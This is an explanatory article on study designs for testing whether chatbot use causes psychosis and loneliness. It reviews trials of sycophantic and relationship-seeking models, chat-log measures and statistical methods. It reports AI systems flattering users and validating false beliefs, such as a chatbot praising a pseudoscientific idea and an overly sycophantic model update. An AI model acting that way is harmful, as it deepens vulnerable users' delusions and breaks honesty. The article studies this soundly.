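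Researchers have proposed a similar cycle for loneliness. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes how people with few social contacts may use AI companions intensively, then see others even less and become lonelier.

If illness and chatbot use increase each other, there may be no single answer to which came first. For example, someone may be mildly suspicious before their first long conversation and become delusional only after weeks of them. A prodrome also develops gradually, so the illness may have no exact start date.

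Even when the order is clear, it does not settle whether the chatbot did harm. A simple invented model shows why. Let S be a person's symptoms, in points above their usual level, and U their chatbot use, in weekly hours above their usual level. Each week the two change as follows:

next week's S = 0.8 × S + b × U

next week's U = 0.8 × U + 0.3 × S

Symptoms and chatbot use would each fall by a fifth every week if neither affected the other. Each point of symptoms adds 0.3 hours of use, and each extra hour of use adds b points of symptoms. The table shows the results after 12 weeks.

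| Starting point | b | Symptoms (points) | Extra use (hours a week) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points of symptoms | 0 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| 10 points of symptoms | 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| 10 points of symptoms | 0.2 | 8.5 | 10.4 |
| 10 hours of extra use | 0.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 |

In the first three rows, the symptoms came first and led to the extra use, but the outcome depends on b. When b is 0, the chatbot does no harm and the person has almost recovered. When b is 0.2, the person is still ill, and the chatbot is causing nearly all of the remaining symptoms.

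The people in the last two rows start in opposite ways, but by week 12 both have about 0.8 points of symptoms for each extra hour of use, and their symptoms and use are still rising. A psychiatrist who met them then could not tell from their current symptoms and use which had come first.

With these numbers, symptoms eventually fade if b is below about 0.13 and keep growing if it is above. A fairly small increase in a chatbot's potency could therefore determine whether a bad week passes or turns into an illness. Real symptoms do not follow such simple equations, and treatment, exhaustion or a worried relative may interrupt the growth. Even if the Vanderbilt researchers had known exactly when each patient first became suspicious, they would still have needed an estimate of b to work out how much the chatbot contributed.

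## What happens when chatbot use is assigned by experiment?

Randomly assigning people to chat with a chatbot for either ten minutes or two hours a day would avoid both confounding and reverse causation, as the THC experiments did. If the two groups then differed by more than chance would produce, earlier sleep problems or symptoms could not explain the difference.

Random assignment has this advantage only for whatever the researchers assigned. If they assign the chatbot's voice but let people choose how long to talk, they can compare the voices experimentally, but their comparison of long and short users is observational, as it would be in a survey. Dropout can also bias the results if people who feel worse leave one group more often than another.

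### Assigned voices and topics

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the main results of the four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three types of conversation. Some participants could talk about anything. Others received a daily prompt, either personal, such as what they were most grateful for, or non-personal, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. Everyone had to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day, with no upper limit.

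People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, depended on it more emotionally, showed more problematic use and socialised less with other people. The differences were small. Each standard deviation of extra daily use was associated with 0.03 points more loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, 0.10 points more dependence on a scale from 1 to 5, and 0.05 points less socialising on a scale from 0 to 5.

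This gradient is observational, because participants chose how long to talk. The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for events during the month, such as a close friend moving away. Fang and colleagues took the starting scores for dependence and problematic use after a week of chatbot use, so the analysis misses any effect of that week on either measure.

Participants also used the chatbot little, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum. The heaviest user averaged 27.7 minutes. Over 28 days, that comes to about two and a half hours for the average participant and 13 hours for the heaviest. The 981 participants exchanged a little over 300,000 messages, or roughly 300 each. The 19 people in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* averaged more than 20,000, though probably over a longer period. Fang and colleagues watched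 for extreme use and saw none, so their gradient is very little help in predicting what happens at five hours a day.

The comparisons between the assigned groups are hard to interpret because they adjust for time spent, which itself depended on the version of ChatGPT people were assigned. At the same daily duration, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. But people spent about 40% more time with the engaging voice than with text, so someone who typed for six minutes a day was an unusually keen user of the text version, while someone who talked to the engaging voice for six minutes was about average. If keen users tend to be lonelier, text will look worse at any given duration even if the voice makes no difference. Comparing the whole groups without adjusting for time would avoid this problem.

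The trial has two other limitations. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed it, and the researchers excluded anyone who missed three days in a row or averaged fewer than ten messages a session. Participants also became slightly less lonely on average and socialised slightly less, but because every group used a chatbot, Fang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT or the time of year was responsible.

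### Potency in five steps

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomised the potency of the chatbot. They worked with Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta whose internal workings are open to researchers. As such a model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Kirk and colleagues trained another list of numbers, a steering vector, on thousands of pairs of replies. One reply in each pair sought a relationship with the user, through warmth, humour, displays of emotion or claims of lived experience, and the other was cold and formal. They then added a multiple of this vector to the activations at one layer:

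new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The model behaves normally when λ is 0, seeks a relationship with the user when λ is positive, and avoids one when λ is negative. Each participant's chatbot had a λ of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, chosen at random. This resembles the laboratory studies that gave volunteers fixed doses of THC.

In a preliminary study, 297 people rated conversations at different settings of λ. Their ratings of how sociable and personal the model seemed rose linearly with λ, and its replies stayed coherent. Steering also largely removes the user's influence on potency. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, the steered model's score moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models that had only written instructions.

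The vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its relationship-seeking. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at a λ of −1.5 to 89% at a λ of 1.5. An effect of λ could therefore come from the model's friendliness or from its readiness to agree, and these may lead to different harms.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 finished. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed emotional topics or government policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. The table compares people assigned a relationship-seeking model with people assigned a relationship-avoiding one.

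| Outcome | Difference | Response to rising λ |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was (0–100) | +7.4 | Peaked at moderate strength |
| Feeling understood by it (0–100) | +10.3 | Peaked at moderate strength |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 | Peaked at moderate strength |
| Intention to seek AI companionship (0–100) | +5.8 | Peaked at moderate strength |
| Belief that AI is really conscious (0–100) | +4.9 | Rose in a straight line |
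| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) | No detectable effect |
| Social health (standard deviations) | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) | No detectable effect |

Attachment was highest at a λ of about 0.5, because the strongest setting put people off. A typical model released in 2025 behaved like the steered model at 0.28, fairly close to that peak. The curve is still evidence of a causal effect, since Hill's gradient need not be a straight line. But researchers who compared only a normal model with an extremely warm one could miss much of the effect.

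Sadness at the end of the week increased over the month in every group, and slightly faster with relationship-seeking models. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. Meanwhile, the novelty wore off, and relationship-seeking models' lead in how engaging people found them fell from 11 points after the first conversation to 4 points after the twentieth.

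The measure of emotional health combined depression, anxiety and general well-being. The result rules out anything more than a tiny average effect, but a few people could still have been seriously harmed. If one user in a hundred got worse by three standard deviations, the average would fall by only 0.03 standard deviations, which is well within the interval.

Participants who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations (interval 0.01 to 0.11). To find out whether the emotional conversations did harm or the policy ones did good, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people in a separate study who had a single session and returned about a month later. The emotional-topics group had about the same emotional health as the single-session group, while the policy group had slightly better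 emotional health. The researchers suggest that people who discussed emotional topics missed a benefit and were not directly harmed.

But the trial did not randomly assign people to one session or a month of sessions. Kirk and colleagues recruited the two groups separately from the same pool of volunteers, so the groups may have differed from the start. At the end, 44% of the month-long group chose to spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the model rather than stop immediately. Their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had one session, but this gap may also reflect initial differences between the groups. The trial therefore provides good evidence on potency but only weak evidence on the number of conversations.

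### What counted as harm

Kirk and colleagues also calculated the number needed to harm, which is the number of people who must be exposed for one more of them to be harmed. It is 1 divided by the difference in risk between the exposed and unexposed groups. The number was 23 for relationship-seeking models compared with relationship-avoiding ones, a difference in risk of about 4 percentage points. It was 11 for people who had both a relationship-seeking model and emotional topics compared with people who had neither, a difference of about 9 percentage points.

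The researchers assessed "harm" here by using participants' ratings to estimate how their liking for the model and their sadness at the end of each week changed over the month. They classed people whose liking fell while their sadness rose as showing signs of dependency, because in addiction people can come to want a drug more while enjoying it less. 23% of participants showed this pattern, and the odds ratios were 1.28 for relationship-seeking models and 1.70 for the combination.

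The main classification used only the direction of the changes in ratings, so someone whose ratings barely moved could count as harmed. People also liked the relationship-seeking models more at first, which left more room for their ratings to fall. Nobody diagnosed the participants with an addiction, and the pattern has no known connection with psychosis, so a number needed to harm of 11 doesn't mean that one user in 11 becomes ill.

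### Assigned sycophancy

Validation of false beliefs is the kind of potency most relevant to delusions. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. The researchers chose prompts in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so that uncritical agreement could cause harm.

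People assigned the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people assigned the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They didn't spend less time with others, and they were neither in a worse mood nor more certain of their views. The effects were not concentrated among people with few social ties or high trust in AI.

In a separate experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three versions without labels and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. If people also prefer such chatbots in everyday life, they will spend more time with more potent chatbots, and a trial that fixes the number and length of conversations will miss any harm from the extra time.

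Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, come closer to studying false beliefs. They start with a theoretical argument that confirmation can mislead even a perfectly logical user. Suppose someone has to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 and guesses "even numbers that go up by two", when the real rule is "even numbers". A sycophantic chatbot offers 8-10-12, which fits both rules but is much more likely under the user's, because the real rule also allows sequences like 2-40-16. If each such example is ten times as likely under the user's rule, and the user initially considers the two rules equally likely, the odds in favour of the wrong rule become 10 to 1 after one example, 100 to 1 after two and 1,000 to 1 after three. The user's mistake is to treat the examples as independent evidence when the chatbot chose them to fit the guess.

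If this argument is right, confidence in a false belief should rise with each confirming reply, which would be a dose–response relationship. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by simulating conversations between a logical user and a sycophantic chatbot.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people, who each played three rounds of the number game with GPT-5.1. When the sequences were random examples of the real rule, 29.5% of participants discovered it. With the chatbot's default behaviour, only 5.9% did, and their confidence rose about as much as when the researchers told the chatbot to confirm people's guesses. The median participant finished in 5.4 minutes. Because everyone played the same number of rounds, the experiment tested the effect of the type of reply, not the amount of chatbot use. A wrong guess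 about numbers is also much easier to give up than a delusion.

The two experiments found different effects on certainty. Sycophantic replies didn't make Ibrahim and colleagues' participants more certain than neutral ones did. This may be because people have settled opinions about their own friendships, but begin the number game with a guess and learn about the rule only from the chatbot. Someone developing a private theory about hidden messages may be more like a player of the number game, because they can learn little about it from friends or books.

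### Comparing a chatbot with no chatbot

A few trials have a comparison group that Fang and colleagues lacked. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people either to talk to Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Loneliness and social health did not differ significantly between the groups. Only 155 people finished, so the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, which is far larger than most effects in this field. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the word games were more habit-forming than Replika four weeks later.

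Some chatbots may help. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a trial of Flourish, a well-being app for students. Loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, but faster among the students who had the app. Flourish was designed to improve well-being, so the result may not apply to using a general chatbot late at night.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked 36 AI services in their browsers. This design comes closest to randomly assigning the amount of use, but it compares ordinary use with almost none, so it cannot show how effects change as use gradually increases.

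The participants who abstained from ChatGPT for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the trial ended. Abstaining had no clear effect on emotional state. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some who gave it up said they had asked friends or colleagues for help instead. Chatbots may therefore increase loneliness slightly even among people who don't treat them as companions.

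The benefit of stopping was unrelated to how much time people had spent with AI each day. If more use caused more loneliness, one would expect the heaviest users to benefit most. The benefit was larger among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, which could mean that cumulative months of use matter more than daily minutes. But neither daily time nor account age was randomised, and early adopters may differ from later ones in many other ways. Daily time was also self-reported, and errors in those reports could hide a real relationship.

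The trial has other weaknesses. Participants knew they had given up AI and may have expected to feel better. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. The trial also included only people willing to stop for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to their chatbots.

### Why no trial has tested psychosis

None of these trials reported psychotic symptoms as an outcome, and the amounts of conversation in them were small.

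| Trial | What chance decided | Conversation per person |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Voice and topic | 2.5 hours on average, 13 at most |
| Kirk and colleagues | Relationship-seeking, topic and memory | 1.7 to 3.3 hours |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | About 3.3 hours or more |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Type of chatbot, or none | 84 to 240 turns |
| Batista and Griffiths | Type of feedback | About 5 minutes |
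| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days or one day without AI | Little or none while abstaining |

The answer matters most for people already at risk of psychosis, and Buck and Maheux say it is unclear whether chatbots help or harm them overall. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that delusions develop when a vulnerable person intensively uses a chatbot that is sycophantic and makes things up. To test this directly, researchers would have to assign vulnerable people to spend hours every night with such a chatbot and record who became ill.

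An ethics committee is very unlikely to allow a trial that assigns people extra hours of chatbot use to see whether they develop delusions, because participants could expect no benefit and the possible harm is severe. By early 2026 the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases of delusions or similar states after long chatbot use, and *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* cites reports linking serious cases to at least 14 deaths. A committee would also require researchers to withdraw anyone who began to show symptoms, so participants would stop using the chatbot before delusions could develop. The THC experiments were easier to justify because they caused only brief symptoms in people at low risk.

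Safeguards reduce exposure to potentially harmful chatbot behaviour even in trials with healthy volunteers. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied the effects of personalised replies by having 992 people discuss relationships with a Google model for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. In a pilot with 119 people, the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, so the researchers changed its instructions for every group before the main trial. This was responsible, but it removed a behaviour that might do harm in ordinary products. In the main trial, people's sense of closeness to the model depended more on repeated conversations than on personalisation. Every group had five conversations, so the finding about repetition does not come from random assignment.

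The trials were also far too small to detect an illness as rare as psychosis. Even at the rate for men in their twenties, only about 0.06 cases would be expected among 1,820 people followed for four weeks. If Kirk and colleagues had examined everyone who finished and found no psychosis, the true risk could still have been about 50 times the usual one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the risk, a trial would need to follow about 57,000 young men in each group for a year. The lack of psychosis in the published results is therefore not evidence that chatbots don't raise the risk of it.

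Researchers could learn more by measuring milder symptoms. They could add a questionnaire on paranoia and unusual beliefs to a trial like that of Ibrahim and colleagues, then compare the groups assigned sycophantic and neutral chatbots. About 1,600 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. Researchers could also ethically assign people at higher risk a less sycophantic chatbot, or less use than usual, and see whether their symptoms decrease.

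## Which measures from chat logs could support or undercut a causal claim?

No trial is likely to test whether long chatbot use causes psychosis, so much of the evidence will have to come from people who decide for themselves how much to use chatbots. Chat logs show when a user sent each message, which gives researchers an advantage over those who studied cannabis, since few patients can say how much they smoked in a particular week four years ago. If researchers can also date the first symptoms, they can check whether the heavy use came before or after them.

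Logs also let researchers check self-reported use. Two weeks after Zhao and colleagues' trial ended, people who had given up AI for a fortnight reported using it less than the comparison group did, but their logged minutes and messages did not differ significantly. Only 326 of the 625 participants shared these records, so the analysis could have missed a real difference.

Each of the six measures in the table could help distinguish harm caused by a chatbot from an illness that would have developed anyway, but each is open to a bias that could produce a misleading result.

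| Measure | Would support a causal effect | Would undercut it | Bias that could mimic either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | Risk rises with hours of use well before the first symptom | The rise disappears without the hours closest to the first symptom | Early illness adds hours; use of other chatbots hides them |
| Longest session | Symptoms begin or worsen soon after an unusually long session | Unusually long sessions begin only after symptoms do | Mania lengthens sessions; a short inactivity cut-off splits them |
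| Night-time share | Night use comes first, then sleep loss, then symptoms | Sleep loss comes before the night use | Shift work or insomnia; the wrong time zone |
| Change from the user's own baseline | Use rises before symptoms, and symptoms ease when use falls | Symptoms rise first, or large changes in use make no difference | A bereavement raises both; everyone's use grows over time |
| Exposure to validating replies | At equal hours, more validation leads to more symptoms later | Validation makes no difference among people who were equally well beforehand | Ill users draw out more validation; raters misjudge long conversations |
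| Model version | Symptoms change when the provider changes the model | Symptoms stay the same although replies change greatly | People choose their model; other features change at the same time |

The share of conversations that take place at night is hard to interpret on its own. In Sehgal and colleagues' study of 766 people's ChatGPT histories, people with at least moderate depressive symptoms had 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for the others. Late conversations may have reduced their sleep and worsened their mood. The researchers list other possible explanations for the difference, including insomnia, anxious rumination, loneliness, caring for someone and shift work. They knew when each conversation took place, but their questionnaire covered only the two weeks before the survey, so they could not tell whether the late nights or the symptoms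 came first.

### Leaving out the months before the first symptom

To find out which came first, researchers can borrow the time gaps that Giordano and colleagues used for cannabis. With chat logs, the method would have four steps:

1. Date each patient's first symptom from interviews and medical notes. Whoever does this should not have seen the chat log, because a strange conversation could influence the date they choose.
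2. Choose a gap, such as three months, and ignore all chatbot use from three months before the first symptom onwards.
3. Match each patient with similar people who stayed well, and ignore their use after the same calendar date. Without this step, the patients' records would end earlier, when chatbots were less popular and worked differently.
4. Compare the remaining use, then repeat the analysis with no gap and with gaps of one, six and twelve months.

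Suppose the heaviest users have an odds ratio of 4 for psychosis with no gap between the use counted and the first symptom. If the ratio is still 3 with a twelve-month gap, early illness is a less likely explanation, though some prodromes last longer than a year. If it falls to 1.1, most of the association came from use in the year before the first symptom. That could mean people who were already becoming ill used chatbots more, or that chatbots do harm quickly. Ms. A became delusional within hours of asking about her brother, so even a one-week gap would exclude those conversations.

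Finding several patients whose chatbot use rose only shortly before their symptoms began would help to separate harm caused by chatbots from an illness that was already developing. An illness that develops over a year would probably raise use gradually over many months. If chatbots do harm within days, use should look normal until just before the symptoms. A sudden crisis such as a break-up could also cause a late rise in use, so researchers would need to ask about life events too.

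A long gap between the chatbot use being measured and the start of symptoms leaves little use to study. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* gives a median of 12 months for chatbot use and 4 months for symptoms. These figures come from different subsets of the reports, but they suggest that a typical person had used a chatbot for about eight months before symptoms began. A twelve-month gap would exclude all of that person's use.

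### Comparing people with themselves

A programmer may use a chatbot for three hours a day for years, while someone else may go from twenty minutes a day to three hours within a week. Both end up with the same daily use, but the sudden increase is more likely to be connected with a sudden illness. Measuring change from each person's own baseline distinguishes the two cases and removes the influence of genes, childhood and anything else that stays constant.

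The simplest version compares two periods in the same patient's life, such as the fortnight before a relapse and a fortnight three months earlier. Suppose 40 patients relapse. Eighteen of them used a chatbot heavily only in the fortnight before the relapse, 6 only in the earlier fortnight, and 16 used it equally in both. The odds ratio leaves out the last group, because their use did not change, so it is 18 ÷ 6, or 3.

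Chatbot use is growing, so people tend to use chatbots more in the later of two fortnights, whether or not they are about to relapse. Researchers should therefore make the same comparison over the same dates in people who stayed well. If 15 of them used a chatbot heavily only in the later fortnight and 10 only in the earlier one, their odds ratio is 1.5. The patients' odds ratio of 3 is then about twice what the growth in use alone would produce.

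Like the fixed-effects model that Fergusson and colleagues used for cannabis, the method cannot account for factors that change along with use, such as a bereavement. An approaching relapse can also increase use, so researchers would have to combine it with time gaps. The method works better for relapses than for first episodes, because doctors who already know a patient are more likely to notice and date the early signs.

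Phang and colleagues tracked individual heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months but did not measure any health outcome. They fitted a straight line to each person's daily share of conversations with signs of emotional involvement. The share stayed flat or fell for most people but rose steadily for a small group. They knew too little about the users to tell whether the model's behaviour or events in these people's lives had caused the increase.

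### Hours that should not produce delusions

If chatbots cause delusions by validating false beliefs, an hour spent fixing a spreadsheet should do much less harm than an hour spent discussing secret messages. Researchers could measure both kinds of use in the same people and compare how strongly each is associated with psychosis.

If the odds ratio for psychological harm is 2 for each extra nightly hour of either personal conversation or coding help, validation from the chatbot would be a poor explanation for both associations. People may be up all night because they are becoming manic, or the lost sleep may do harm whatever they talk about. If the odds ratio is 2 for personal conversation but 1 for coding help, a general increase in energy or free time cannot easily explain the difference. Giordano and colleagues' results for opiates and sedatives served a similar purpose in research on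 cannabis.

Even the second result would not settle whether chatbot use causes harm, because illness can change what people discuss as well as how long they talk. For example, someone in a prodrome, the early phase of an illness, may switch from asking about spreadsheets to asking about coincidences. Researchers would still need to show that the change of subject came before the first symptoms.

Technical conversations can also be harmful. Nine of the 19 logs in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. In one exchange that could be mistaken for ordinary software work, a chatbot told a user that an idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". A classifier based only on topic might label this exchange as coding help, so it would need to take the chatbot's replies into account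 too. Researchers should also check some of the conversations labeled harmless by hand.

A comparison that works for delusions may not work for other outcomes. Participants in Zhao and colleagues' study became less lonely when they went without AI, even though topics related to relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the conversations they shared. Hours of practical use may therefore themselves affect loneliness.

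### Outages, caps and model changes

A natural experiment avoids some of these problems because something other than the user's health changes how much they use the chatbot. Suppose a chatbot stops working from 11 p.m. to 3 a.m. one night. Researchers could compare how long people who usually use it during those hours slept that night with how long they slept on the same weekday in other weeks. If the outage reduced their use by 40 minutes on average and they slept 10 minutes longer, they would lose about 15 minutes of sleep for each hour of use.

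This calculation resembles the one in Mendelian randomisation and needs a similar assumption, that the outage affected sleep only by reducing chatbot use. That assumption fails if people stay up trying to reconnect. If they switch to another company's chatbot, the first company's log will show a larger fall in use than there really was, and the estimated effect will be too small. An outage is also far too short for a study of psychotic illness, because fewer than one first episode a day would be expected even among a million users.

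Usage caps can last for months. If a provider lowered its daily message limit, researchers could compare changes in symptoms between people who used to exceed the new limit and people who used to stay just below it. This assumes that symptoms in the two groups would have changed in the same way without the new limit. That is doubtful if researchers define the groups by use in the week before the change, because some of the heavier users will have been having an unusually bad week and would have recovered anyway. Using average use over several earlier months is safer. The capped group should still include people who pay to avoid the cap, because they may be the most attached to the chatbot.

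Model changes alter how strongly a given amount of use affects people, rather than how much they use the chatbot. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that it acknowledged had made the model excessively sycophantic. If sycophancy makes delusions worse, users' symptoms should have increased after the update and decreased after its withdrawal. A rise and fall at those times would be more persuasive than a rise alone, because few other causes would start and stop on the same dates.

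*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* gives weak evidence of a rise in harm. Of the 185 reports, 86 gave the month the harm began, and these months clustered between April and September 2025. But ChatGPT also gained memory across conversations in April 2025, and kept it after the sycophantic update was withdrawn. The researchers add that more people were using chatbots by then. The support group also began collecting reports in August 2025, which would favour recent cases, and news coverage that summer may have prompted people to come forward.

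The update was available too briefly to show much in medical records, especially if delusions take weeks to develop. Researchers could look for faster changes, such as longer sessions or more messages that express unusual beliefs. To separate the effects of sycophancy from those of memory, they would need to know when each user received each feature, or compare users who had memory on with those who had turned it off. Because people choose that setting, the two groups may differ in other ways.

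When a company retires a model, its users have to move to another one. Researchers can compare these users with people who were already using a different model.

| Users with new psychotic symptoms, per 10,000 | Before the retirement | After the retirement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the retired model | 30 | 22 | −8 |
| Already used another model | 20 | 17 | −3 |

Symptoms fell in both groups, perhaps because of the season. The extra fall of 5 per 10,000 is the estimated benefit of the retirement. The estimate is right only if symptoms would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the retirement. Researchers can partly check this by comparing the groups' trends in the preceding months to see whether they were parallel.

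Retiring a model can also cause distress, since some users feel they have lost a friend. Symptoms might therefore rise at first even if the old model was more dangerous. A retirement works best as a natural experiment when the company moves everyone on the same day, because if users can pay to keep the old model, those who do are probably the most attached.

### When symptoms and use affect each other

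Without a natural experiment, researchers have to adjust for differences between heavy and light users, and ordinary adjustment does not work well when illness and use influence each other. Lost sleep can be both a cause and a result of heavy use, as in Ms. A's case, and so can early symptoms. Researchers who ignored these factors would attribute too much harm to the chatbot, but adjusting for them in every week would hide some of the harm.

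Marginal structural models deal with this by weighting people differently. For each week, researchers estimate how likely each person was to use the chatbot as much as they did, given their earlier sleep, symptoms and use. The person's weight is 1 divided by that probability, so people whose use was less likely count for more. The table shows one week for 1,000 invented users.

| Earlier sleep | Use this week | People | Probability of that use | Weight | Weighted number |
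|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Heavy | 300 | 75% | 1.33 | 400 |
| Bad | Light | 100 | 25% | 4 | 400 |
| Good | Heavy | 150 | 25% | 4 | 600 |
| Good | Light | 450 | 75% | 1.33 | 600 |

Before weighting, 67% of heavy users and 18% of light users had slept badly beforehand. After weighting, the figure is 40% in both groups. If 10% of bad sleepers and 2% of good sleepers develop symptoms however much they use the chatbot, the unweighted risk is 7.3% for heavy users and 3.5% for light users, even though heavy use causes no harm. The weighted risk is 5.2% in both groups.

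Researchers multiply each person's weekly weights together across the weeks studied. The weights account for sleep before each week's use but do not hold later sleep constant. If heavy use this week keeps someone awake next week, and that makes them paranoid, the estimate includes that harm.

The method still depends on measuring everything important that influences both use and symptoms. The timestamps in a chat log don't show when someone was asleep. Hudon and Stip recommend digital phenotyping, which uses phones or other devices to record people's behaviour in daily life, and this could supply data on sleep. The weighting couldn't account for events that no record mentions, such as a break-up.

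Weighting also works only if every kind of person has some chance of both heavy and light use. If everyone who becomes manic uses a chatbot all night, there are no light users in that state to compare them with. Very unlikely patterns of use also produce very large weights. A bad sleeper in the example who used the chatbot lightly for five weeks in a row could have a weight of 4⁵, and so count as 1,024 people. Researchers can limit these weights, but that brings back some of the original bias.

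### Why long conversations get flagged

All these designs need accurate labels for what the logs contain. As with ratings of potency, a classifier that labels a whole conversation because of a single message is more likely to mislabel long conversations. Even if it wrongly flags just 1% of harmless messages, it will flag most harmless conversations with 200 messages.

The same problem affects the date of the first symptom. At that error rate, the first false alarm comes after 100 messages on average, which takes about a day for someone who sends 100 messages a day and about 50 days for someone who sends two a day. If researchers used the first flagged message to date the start of an illness, heavy users would seem to fall ill sooner after they began using the chatbot.

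Error rates can be much higher than 1%. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a language model flagged 81 messages as suicidal and 133 as violent. Human reviewers confirmed 69 of the suicidal messages (85%) but only 82 of the violent ones (62%). These logs came from people who had reported harm. Among ordinary users, a larger share of flags would probably be false because fewer messages would show real symptoms.

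Suppose a classifier screens a million users for a first episode of psychosis and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy ones. It would produce about 10,000 false positives, against roughly 270 real cases a year. If it wrongly flags 1% of light users but 5% of heavy users because they write more, heavy use will appear to raise the risk nearly fivefold even if it has no effect.

Sampling the same number of messages from every user would reduce this bias, though false alarms would still far outnumber real cases. Language is also a weak sign of illness in a single person. Sehgal and colleagues tried to identify people with at least moderate depressive symptoms from the language in their ChatGPT histories. Their best model found 49% of these people, and only 34% of those it picked out had such symptoms. The diagnosis should therefore come from a clinical interview or medical records rather than the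 chat log.

### How many users would a study need?

*International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies of adults aged 18 to 64 and estimated 26.6 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year (interval 22.0 to 31.7). At that rate, researchers would expect about three new cases a year among 10,000 users and about 270 among a million.

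The table shows how many people researchers would need to follow for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a higher risk among the heaviest tenth of users. The calculation assumes the average rate above, perfect records of use and no confounding.

| True risk in the heaviest tenth, compared with the rest | Cases needed | Users followed for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | About 530 | 2 million |
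| 2 times | About 180 | 680,000 |
| 3 times | About 70 | 270,000 |

A real study would need more people, because errors in measuring use would hide part of the effect. To test for a dose–response relationship, researchers would also have to divide the cases among several levels of use.

Researchers could need far fewer people if they started with patients and compared them with healthy people, as Di Forti and colleagues did for cannabis. If a tenth of healthy people are heavy chatbot users, about 280 patients and 280 healthy people would be enough to detect an odds ratio of 2. But people who agree to share their logs may differ from those who refuse, which could bias the comparison.

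Measured rates also depend on how researchers find cases. Jongsma and colleagues report that studies based on population registers found about 2.5 times the rate of schizophrenia found by studies that counted people's first contact with services. Researchers who compared chatbot users' rates from one type of source with the general population's rates from the other could easily mistake this gap for an effect of chatbots.

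### Linking chat logs to health records

Chatbot companies have the logs, while hospitals and health registers have the diagnoses. Medical notes alone contain too little information about patients' chatbot use. Danish researchers searched psychiatric notes for mentions of chatbots, but PsyPost points out that their search terms focused mostly on one brand, so they probably missed patients who used others.

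Swedish researchers could link conscripts' answers to hospital registers through personal identity numbers, but chatbot accounts usually have no such number. Phang and colleagues note that ChatGPT did not collect basic information such as users' gender. They could link survey answers to conversations only through OpenAI's internal account identifiers, and to protect privacy they did not link those results to any other information about the users.

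A study of psychosis would have to ask each participant for access to both chat logs and medical records, ideally while they are well. People may be unable to give valid consent during a psychotic episode, and after recovering they may decide based on whether they blame the chatbot. The provider could then replace each name with a code and send researchers the daily minutes, the model version and the classifier's scores without the text. A separate organisation could add the diagnoses, so that the provider never learned who had become ill.

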